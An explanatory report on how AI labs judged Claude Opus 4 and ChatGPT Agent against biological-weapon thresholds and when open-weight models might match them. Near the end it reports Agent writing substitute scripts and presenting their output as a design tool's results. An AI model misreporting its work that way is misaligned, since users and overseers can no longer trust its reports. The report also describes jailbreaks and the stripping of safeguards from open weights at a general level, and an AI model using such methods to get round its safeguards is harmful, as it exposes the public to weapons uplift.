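# Forecasting when open-weight AI models match the first systems given stricter biological safeguards

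## Open weights, biology tests and how a lag is measured

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5, keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own service. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The most capable models have usually been closed, and open-weight models have matched them some months later.

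That delay became more important in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each applied stricter biological safeguards to a system because they could not rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic did so in May for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did so in July for ChatGPT Agent. Such safeguards keep a capability from the public only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Forecasters therefore added the usual delay between closed and open-weight models to the dates of the two decisions to project when anyone could download a comparable model.

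### What a developer gives up on release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access to AI models, from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights and finally weights released with the training data and code. "Open-weight" is a weaker condition than "open source". Most developers who publish weights keep their data and training code private, and some attach licence conditions. People can misuse a model without the data or training code, because the weights are enough to run it.

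Publishing a model's weights benefits users, who can run it on private machines without sending sensitive data to anyone, adapt it to a neglected language or to medical note-taking, and rely on it to stay the same. Researchers who cannot afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model can still study how one works internally.

The drawback is that downloaded weights contain none of the safeguards a developer can place around a closed model. Questions to a closed model pass through computers that the developer controls, so filters can check each question before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. Staff can look for patterns of misuse, ask customers to prove who they are, and ban accounts. If outsiders find a way round the filters, the developer can repair them for everyone at once. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical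 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that a developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but that anyone running the model can trivially disable them.

Safeguards trained into the model itself, such as refusing dangerous requests, remain when the weights are released. But anyone who has the weights can alter them, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough alteration will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them laborious. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data looks more durable, since a model cannot easily reproduce what it never learned. In some experiments this greatly reduced what a model knew about dangerous biology, but in at least one other it did not work.

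The developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant obstacle for casual users, but a determined person needs only one surviving copy.

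The length of the delay matters because defenders can use that time to prepare. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as a window in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before the same abilities circulate without the same safeguards. For biology, Bengio and colleagues list preparations such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, building networks that detect outbreaks early, and stockpiling vaccines and medical equipment. Few of these can be put in place within a few months.

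### Uplift and capability thresholds

How much this matters for a particular model depends on the model's uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources such as web search. If 20 of 100 volunteers complete a laboratory procedure using the web alone, and 30 of another 100 complete it using the web and a model, the uplift is ten percentage points.

Measured uplift depends on which tools the comparison group can use. If the group can use last year's models, each new model will seem to add little, even while the total help available keeps growing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) avoids this by fixing the baseline at the tools available in 2021. Many studies instead use ordinary internet access as the baseline, so uplift figures from two studies can be compared only if their baselines are similar.

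Researchers also cannot run the experiment on the task that worries them. Arms treaties and national security law restrict such work, and published results might help an attacker. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers often use harmless substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Much of the remaining evidence comes from written tests, which are far cheaper.

The companies are concerned about novices, meaning the many people who have some scientific education but lack a specialist's experience. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives the example of someone with an undergraduate STEM degree.

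Anthropic and OpenAI both base their policies on capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which a company's own rules require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's relevant threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold, called High capability, if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. The two definitions are similar, but OpenAI's wording does not mention deployment. Neither includes a number, so someone at the company has to decide which test results amount to "significant" or "meaningful" help.

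Anthropic also decided in advance that if it cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, it will act as though the model had crossed it. The date on which a company tightens its safeguards is therefore the date on which it could no longer show that a model was far enough below the threshold. That model, and any open-weight model that later matches it, may still fall short of the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.0 in February of that year, but the forecasts start from decisions that the companies made under the 2025 policies.

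OpenAI reserves these rules for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which either happen at once or leave no feasible remedy. Such harms may not be preceded by smaller accidents to learn from, and OpenAI accepts in a footnote that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never occurred. The case for safeguards before any harm occurs is stronger for open weights, because developers cannot withdraw them after release.

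A company that uses a capability threshold will sometimes restrict a model that would have done no damage, because knowing how to make a weapon is not enough to make one. Bengio and colleagues cite some experts who hold that equipment, regulated materials and the difficulty of the procedures remain serious obstacles for novices. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI agreed that physical access to laboratories and materials is a barrier, though not an absolute one. A capability threshold leaves that dispute aside and covers the part of the problem that a developer can test before release.

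### The Virology Capabilities Test

The main public measure of that part is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, an organisation working on pandemic prevention, published with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025. Its troubleshooting questions describe an experiment, often with a photograph of the result, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test is meant to cover knowledge that laboratory workers pick up from colleagues and seldom write down.

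To build it, SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was nearly six years) and asked them for problems from their own laboratory work. Sixty-eight contributors supplied more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each question double-blind, and SecureBio then removed every question that non-experts could answer using web search. Of the 322 questions left, 221 include an image.

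To set a human baseline, SecureBio gave expert virologists questions matched to the specialties they had named. The experts averaged 22.1% with internet access, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short announcement of the results. OpenAI's o3, released the same month, scored 43.8%. These scores cover different questions, because o3 took the whole test and each expert took only part of it. In a fairer comparison, which scored o3 against each expert on that expert's own questions, o3 beat 94% of the experts.

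Older models had also done well. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, which ranked at the 75th percentile of the experts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed the median expert as early as February 2024, more than a year before anyone published a test that could show it. Yet as of mid-May 2025, Anthropic still applied its ordinary safeguards to all its models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Beating most virologists on the VCT was evidently not enough, by itself, to count as crossing the threshold, and no particular VCT score marks it.

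The low human average also needs careful interpretation, because each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio thinks the results show that individual experts are worse than expected at matching their field's consensus, while models are good at it because they trained on the whole field's writing. In a few cases the models consistently disagreed with the key, which led SecureBio to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. Scores near the top of the scale may therefore be less meaningful than scores in the middle.

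SecureBio left general molecular and cell biology out of the test, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. Scientists use the remaining methods every day for beneficial research, and SecureBio states that the test does not measure hazard as such. The largest omission is hands-on work. A high score shows that a model can give the advice an experienced colleague would give, but not that a person who follows the advice will get the experiment to work. In April 2025, the laboratory studies that could show this were still to come.

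A related objection is that only someone fairly skilled would get far enough to need such advice, or know how to ask for it. SecureBio concedes part of this and replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a person to the point of getting stuck. That is plausible, but the VCT did not test it, because it did not have novices work with a model. It measures only one ingredient of uplift. Its scores do leave room for models to differ, whereas a SecureBio speaker in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* described many other biology tests as "pretty much saturated". A test on which every recent model scores near the top cannot show which of them is behind.

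### Two ways of being behind

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on one date. If test scores are plotted against release dates, with one line for the best closed model so far and another for the best open-weight model so far, the lag is the horizontal distance between the lines and the score gap is the vertical distance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses this kind of chart for its own estimates.

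An invented example, with all releases on the first of the month, shows how the two come apart.

| Score | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | January | July | 6 months |
| 50 | April | November | 7 months |
| 70 | October | none by December | not yet known |

Between 1 September and 1 December, the score gap doubles from 10 points (50 against 40) to 20 (70 against 50), while the lag grows only from six months to seven. Converting points into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising, and that speed varies.

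The closed model from October is the hardest to account for. In December it is two months old and no open-weight model has matched it, so its lag is at least two months but could be three or thirty. The score gap fully includes this model, but the average lag leaves it out. December's average of 6.5 months is therefore based only on the two older levels, and it can't be used to predict when the third will be matched. If an open-weight model reaches 70 in the following January, the average over all three levels will be 5.3 months. If that takes until the following October, the average will be 8.3 months.

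Every lag computed from matched levels excludes whatever the newest closed models have added. Epoch AI, for example, measures the horizontal distance only across the range "where such lines can be drawn". Using data from 17 June 2026 from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2, at 51 points, matched the closed GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long open-weight models will take to gain the other nine points. An average of such lags understates the delay in matching the newest closed models if they are unusually hard to match, and overstates it if open-weight developers are speeding up.

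The measured lag also depends on what counts as a match. Because test scores are noisy, Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as having caught up when its score is not significantly lower than the closed model's. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of general ability, DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, and Epoch counted it as having caught up after about 14 months. Requiring a score of 126 would have produced a longer lag.

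Forecasters in 2025 were in the same position as the person in December in the example. They were starting from new reference systems, meaning closed models given stricter biological safeguards, but their lags came from older models and mostly from tests of general ability. The choice of test matters because the lag depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes 2026 findings of an average lag of four months on general ability, six to seven months on hacking, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. None of these findings covers virology. For a reference system from May 2025, a four-month lag gives September 2025 and a seven-month lag gives December, but the lag in biology may match neither. Any such forecast therefore has to use a reference system's date and a lag to estimate when an open-weight equivalent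 will appear, and specify how equivalence is measured.

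## May 2025: Anthropic applies stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4 was the first model it released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards. It released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the baseline it had used for every earlier Claude model.

Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its policy required them in that case, even though the company had not found that the model had crossed the threshold. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports the company's tests of both models, Anthropic measures that help against what people could do with the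 tools available in 2023.

The test results only partly explain the timing. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that its next most advanced model would get the extra protections even if nobody had yet shown that it needed them. Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold to go without them, but it had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the protections working before they became necessary, and it expected to learn from running them. The date therefore reflects Anthropic's release schedule as well as the model's level of ability. If Anthropic had released the same model two months later, any projection counted from its release would also start two months later.

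The decision was also provisional. Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

### The planning trial

Anthropic put most weight on what it calls rule-out evaluations, which are tests meant to show that a model is below a threshold. A low enough score shows that it is, but a high score leaves open whether the model is over the threshold. Tests that could show a model is over the threshold are harder to run because they usually need human volunteers.

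The most important of these human trials measured planning. Anthropic recruited outside participants in groups of eight to ten and gave them up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. All groups had internet access, and all but the control group also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

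The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculated uplift here by dividing each group's score by the control group's, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had tested in an earlier round, had an uplift of 1.53 under the updated rubric.

For this trial, Anthropic had decided that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

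That caution looks reasonable given how small the groups were. The company reported a margin of ±13 percentage points for both the control average and the Opus 4 average. At the ends of those ranges, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. An Opus 4 average of 70% instead of 63% would have reached the lower line exactly.

However, graders judged that every participant's plan contained critical failures, including the plans written with Opus 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that plans written with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than the control group's. Anthropic also calls trials of this kind substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios, which depend on practical skill, access to materials and persistence as well as a good plan.

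### What the other tests ruled out

The table shows the main results that Anthropic weighed against the novice threshold. The two long-form virology scores count the best of five attempts.

| Test | Line Anthropic had set | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8× or less acceptable, 5× or more significant risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
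| Long-form virology, task 2 | below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the expert average | above the line | above the line |
| Weapons knowledge questions | matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench, four research skills | human level on all four | three | none |

The long-form virology tasks came closest to a positive finding. They test whether a model working as an agent, with software tools and many steps to complete, can plan a whole process. On the first task, Opus 4 scored above the level Anthropic had named as evidence of crossing the threshold, but the company wrote only that the results increased its concern. Counting the best of five attempts overstates a model's ability, since a novice with five answers may not know which one is right. Anthropic made the same argument about a different biology test in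 the same document, and preferred the average score there.

Sonnet 4 scored in the middle range on both tasks, where the scheme calls for further evaluation, so these results weren't enough to clear it either. The case for leaving it under ASL-2 rested more on the planning trial and expert opinion.

Those experts were Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience, who questioned the models over three days and wrote a judgement instead of giving a score. They judged that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, while Sonnet 4 showed some improvement but too little to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many people. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

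Results on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards. Anthropic had set the threshold at the average expert score, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded. Opus 4 scored slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower.

Opus 4 scored below the thresholds on three tests. It answered one fewer weapons knowledge question correctly than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic considers these scores unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. On LAB-Bench, a public test of biology research skills, Opus 4 reached human level on everything except reading figures. On a sequence-design test from SecureBio, every model met some but not all of the criteria. These results are mildly reassuring, but each test covers a narrow skill, and a model that reads figures badly could still help a novice write a plan.

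Anthropic did rule out the next threshold, ASL-4, which at the time concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Its policy required this before it could release Opus 4 under ASL-3. On a creative biology test, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 against 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7, a difference well within the margins of error. It scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of six computational biology tasks. A specialist who spent two days with it found it about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without safeguards.

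Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was blunter in a TIME interview reposted by Longterm Wiki. Asked about novices trying to produce a pandemic virus, he said "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". The system card contains no such estimate, though it says Anthropic uses a probabilistic model to translate test results into real-world risk.

### What ASL-3 added

ASL-3 has two parts, one that restricts what users can get from the model and one that protects the weights from theft.

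The main restriction on use is a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan questions and answers passing through Anthropic's service and block a narrow range of harmful material. At launch, that range covered only biological weapons. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards on question after question. Anthropic concentrates on these because the experts it consulted expect a weapons project to take a long time and need repeated help, so a single leaked fact matters much less. The company also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, watches forums and black markets for them, and aims to reinforce the classifiers within days or weeks of finding one. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate research.

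Anthropic tested Opus 4 on tens of thousands of plainly harmful requests on many subjects. Without the classifiers, the model responded harmlessly 98.43% of the time, slightly less often than Sonnet 3.7, in part because Opus 4 was better at biology. When Anthropic reran the biology requests with the classifiers on, the classifiers blocked every harmful response, and the overall figure rose to 98.76%. The test requests were simple, however, and Anthropic acknowledges that its bounty programme and other testing found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks.

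The second part consists of more than 100 security controls. For example, a second person must approve any employee's access to the model's weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, this limit slows down theft and makes it easier to detect. The controls are meant to stop criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not the most capable state attackers.

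Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed this part of the standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of users having access to models without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft.

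If a developer published the weights of a comparable model, users could run it without the classifiers, and the security controls would have nothing left to protect. The ASL-3 standard also requires testers to show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic notes in a footnote that this "may be difficult or impossible" if a developer releases the weights. The developer of an open-weight model as capable as Opus 4 would therefore struggle to meet the standard, however carefully it had trained the model.

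Anthropic did not apply the safeguards to every use of its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, based on the company's August 2026 risk report, that the classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms through which Anthropic collects human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the same report, describes how the company raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing the gap, though no higher than "low". Outside vendors had vetted these users, so the gap was much smaller than a public release would have been, but access to Opus 4 was still somewhat less restricted than the announcement implied.

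### Ho and Berg's critique

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI three weeks after the launch, Ho and Berg (2025) examined how eight companies test their models for biological risk. They credited Anthropic with the fullest reporting. Anthropic had described ten biology evaluations for Opus 4, compared with OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini. But they could not work out where the thresholds for the planning trial came from, and the upper one did not seem to make sense to them.

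The difficulty is arithmetical. The control group scored 25%, so uplift of 5 times would require a score of 125%. If a perfect plan scores 100%, the ratio could never have exceeded 4. Anthropic also gave the upper line in a second form, as "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Read as a simple subtraction, that would require 105%, which is also out of reach. Ho and Berg suggested another reading:

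raw uplift = (score with model − control score) ÷ score with model

This formula gives exactly 0.8 when the score with the model is five times the control score, so the two forms of the line are equivalent. Neither can be reached if the control score is 25%. The formula would give Opus 4 about 0.6.

Ho and Berg acknowledged that the scale might go above 100%, since Anthropic had not published its range. Alternatively, Anthropic may have chosen its multiples before it knew how well the control group would do, since a ratio of 5 is attainable whenever the control group scores 20% or less. In either case, the upper threshold had little bearing on the decision. Anthropic explained the lower threshold, which did matter, only by referring to its own threat analysis.

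Anthropic had said it withheld details because some of its thresholds and results are sensitive, and because it worried that describing its threat scenarios could encourage misuse. It shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. Ho and Berg accepted part of this reasoning, but pointed out that some of the missing details, such as the range of possible scores, seem unlikely to help an attacker. They also noted that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra work. That incentive seems a poor explanation of this case, since Anthropic took on the extra work even though the result was within its own acceptable limit.

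Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot put an open-weight model through the planning trial to see whether it matches Opus 4. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini about as capable overall as Opus 4, but they could not tell how it would have done in the trial. They also found no published information on whether Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, which all release open-weight models, had tested for biological risk.

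Comparisons therefore have to rely on public tests such as the VCT. Anthropic called the VCT saturated because its models had outscored human experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since even o3's score, the best on record, was far from perfect. The disagreement is partly about what "saturated" means. Anthropic could no longer use the VCT to show that a model was below expert level, but the test could still rank models.

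Ho and Berg's deeper objection was that none of the tests addressed the strongest sceptics' argument that a lack of hands-on skill and laboratory access stops amateurs. They suspected that the sceptics overstate the importance of hands-on skill, but thought that only physical laboratory trials could settle the matter. Anthropic conceded much of this. It was unsure how far theoretical knowledge can replace practical skill, and it was already funding laboratory studies. In September 2025 it described the size of the risk as a subject of "healthy debate" among its staff.

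Ho and Berg nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified". They thought the evidence did not strongly support the idea that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but was too weak to rule it out. Anthropic's rule requires stricter safeguards when that possibility can't be ruled out. The conclusion depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Under a rule that restricts a model until tests clear it, poor tests lead to earlier safeguards. Someone who wanted positive evidence of danger first could leave Opus 4 under ASL-2 based on the same results.

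### What happened to the judgement

Anthropic did not return Opus 4 to the lower standard. As of September 2025, the Opus 4 family was still the only model family with the new classifiers. By February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), ASL-3 also covered Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, while Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 remained under ASL-2.

Anthropic had been unable to classify Opus 4, but it now required ASL-3 for any model with similar or greater general capabilities. It compared models using automated tests and kept the expensive human trials for weaker models that might qualify for the lighter standard. Opus 4.6 never went through the planning trial, and the report gives Opus 4's result of 2.53 instead.

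On the tests that Anthropic did rerun, Opus 4.6 was clearly stronger. It scored 91% on the second long-form virology task and 48.3% on the VCT, and it beat the human baseline on all four LAB-Bench skills. Even so, Anthropic wrote only that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the threshold, with high uncertainty. It said it was still significantly uncertain about the risk from Opus 4 itself because it did not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about the value of practical know-how, and its tests used safer substitutes for the real tasks.

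Anthropic also changed the threshold that month, and its rewritten policy calls it "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production". The threshold no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic thinks depend more on access to materials than on knowledge, and it now specifies weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The test is still whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. A separate threshold covers novel weapons. Anthropic (2026) revised it in May 2026 to track that threat more closely, and the test is now whether a model could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's later system cards call the two thresholds CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones.

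Anthropic's language about CB-1, the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, became firmer as its models improved. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 protections equivalent to ASL-3 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic then wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and it used the same verb for Claude Opus 5. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities".

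Anthropic made no such finding about Opus 4 in any of these documents. In September 2026, it said that older models including Opus 4 had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research, WDBO reported. It added that the safeguards on those models had mostly aimed to keep novices from recreating known weapons. The threshold in that statement applies to expert users, so whether Opus 4 could significantly help a novice remained open. A forecaster who started from a model that Anthropic judged to have crossed the novice threshold, such as Mythos 5.1, would begin counting more than a year after May 2025.

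## July 2025: OpenAI treats ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after the release of Opus 4, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent and for the first time treated a system as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Agent belongs to the same model family as o3, which OpenAI had released in April, but has more tools. It can research a question through many web searches, click through websites in its own browser, run code, and read files from accounts the user connects.

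OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the decision as a precaution. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High capability, and Agent was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that recent improvements that might each look minor could together take a model over the threshold.

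*OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who called the risk "very real" but said "we can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice. He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on knowledge and laboratory skill being scarce. He thought that Agent, without safeguards, could narrow the knowledge gap.

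OpenAI's framework requires a High model to have strong safeguards against misuse before release, as well as tighter security. In April, OpenAI had written in that framework that its confidence in releasing models came from the "models' own limitations". With Agent, it relied on the safeguards instead. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it bans users who try to build weapons. It also passes all of Agent's traffic through a fast classifier that identifies biology content and then a slower reasoning model that checks whether an answer is safe to show. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the slower model caught 84% of the dangerous ones.

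### What the biology tests found

OpenAI ran its main biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of Agent, which it had trained not to refuse. The table compares that version with human experts and o3. A consensus baseline is the score from using the experts' most common answer to each question.

| Internal test | Human baseline | ChatGPT Agent | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the stages of making a biological threat | none given | above 20% at every stage | o3 with browsing also above 20% |
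| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | average expert 40% | above the baseline | no higher |
| Protocol troubleshooting, 108 questions | median expert 42%, consensus 54% | below both | higher |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus 80% | between the two | no higher |

The virology result does little to distinguish Agent from earlier models, because even the much older GPT-4o beat the experts. OpenAI was using an easy format in which the model picks a single answer. OpenAI later switched, on SecureBio's recommendation, to a format that gives credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. The 22.1% expert average comes from that harder format.

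Agent's only clear lead was in protocol troubleshooting, where the questions describe a failed experiment and ask how to fix it. The lead is less impressive than it looks, because Agent scored below the median expert's 42% and therefore below the 43% that OpenAI had reported in April for a helpful-only o3 with browsing. OpenAI later lowered the o3 figure after removing more cases in which the model could have found the answers online.

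OpenAI also gave eight members of SecureBio's AI group access to the helpful-only version. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks, but better on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. They also tested it on 15 VCT questions that o3 usually got wrong and 10 that o3 always got right. Agent likewise failed the hard questions and answered the easy ones correctly.

The most striking difference came from World-Class Biology, a test of knowledge that few scientists have. SecureBio chose ten questions that require searching the literature and that o3 usually gets wrong. Agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If o3 had a 15% chance on each question, it would get four or more right in only about one run in twenty, so luck is unlikely to explain Agent's score. But choosing questions that o3 gets wrong favours any other model, and ten questions is a very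 small sample.

The remaining results were mixed. Agent got further than earlier models on a task about acquiring a pathogen, though it only partly succeeded. It scored perfectly in nearly every run of a DNA design task, but so did o3 when SecureBio tested it for a later system card. When Agent could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results, a failure SecureBio had also seen in o3. Agent scored below o3 in two comparisons, on human pathogens and molecular biology, but these are hard to interpret because Agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches.

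Seven other biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with the model. They rated its success at the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a 1-to-10 scale. On knowledge questions, it approached specialist level. They expected it to be most useful to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model made errors that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for semi-experienced people. They were more worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

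### The novice quizzes

OpenAI also ran a controlled study with novices to test its safeguards, so the participants used a pre-release version of the actual product, which could refuse their questions. They were contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering other than biology. Each took one 60-minute quiz with search engines but no language model, and then a second quiz with Agent. One quiz was about a toxin and the other about a bacterium. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

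| Quiz | Without Agent | With Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Bacterium | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations. Judging by the published margins of error, that is about 13 percentage points on the toxin quiz and 16 on the bacterium quiz. OpenAI tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Values so close to 1 are evidence that the true effect was smaller than 0.6, especially for the bacterium quiz, but they do not show that it was zero. On the toxin quiz, the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of nearly 15 points.

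OpenAI concluded only that Agent had no large effect in this setting. The result is somewhat reassuring about the product, but it is weak evidence about whether the underlying model had reached the threshold, because the safeguards may have prevented it from helping. An hour is also short compared with the weeks or months that OpenAI expects a real attempt to take, and everyone used Agent in the second quiz, when they may have been tired or better practised.

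### Why Agent and not o3?

These results make it hard to explain why OpenAI treated Agent as High but not o3. In o3's system card, OpenAI had judged that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. Several tests indicated that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help, and OpenAI expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". It had already written the same about deep research, an earlier tool for searching the web and writing reports.

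The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* disputes the judgement on o3. The model matched or substantially beat the expert baselines on most of the tests, and the essay argues that such results suggest dangerous capability and "certainly don't seem to rule it out". OpenAI had not explained how it turned test scores into an estimate of uplift, or what result would have changed its mind. The criticism is fair, but o3 fell short of the consensus baselines on two of the tests, and the published evidence could support either classification.

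Agent's tools partly explain its improvement over o3. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* identified World-Class Biology and the pathogen task as the tests where Agent outperformed o3, and searching and taking many steps help on both. o3 and deep research could already browse, but Agent combined several abilities in one system. The evidence that this combination helped with dangerous work consisted of a few small tests and the impressions of expert users.

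OpenAI attributed its decision to the trend in model capabilities. If each model is only slightly better than the last, a developer that waits for a dramatic jump may never find a reason to act. That is a good reason to tighten safeguards at some point, but it doesn't determine which point, since OpenAI could have made the same argument for o3.

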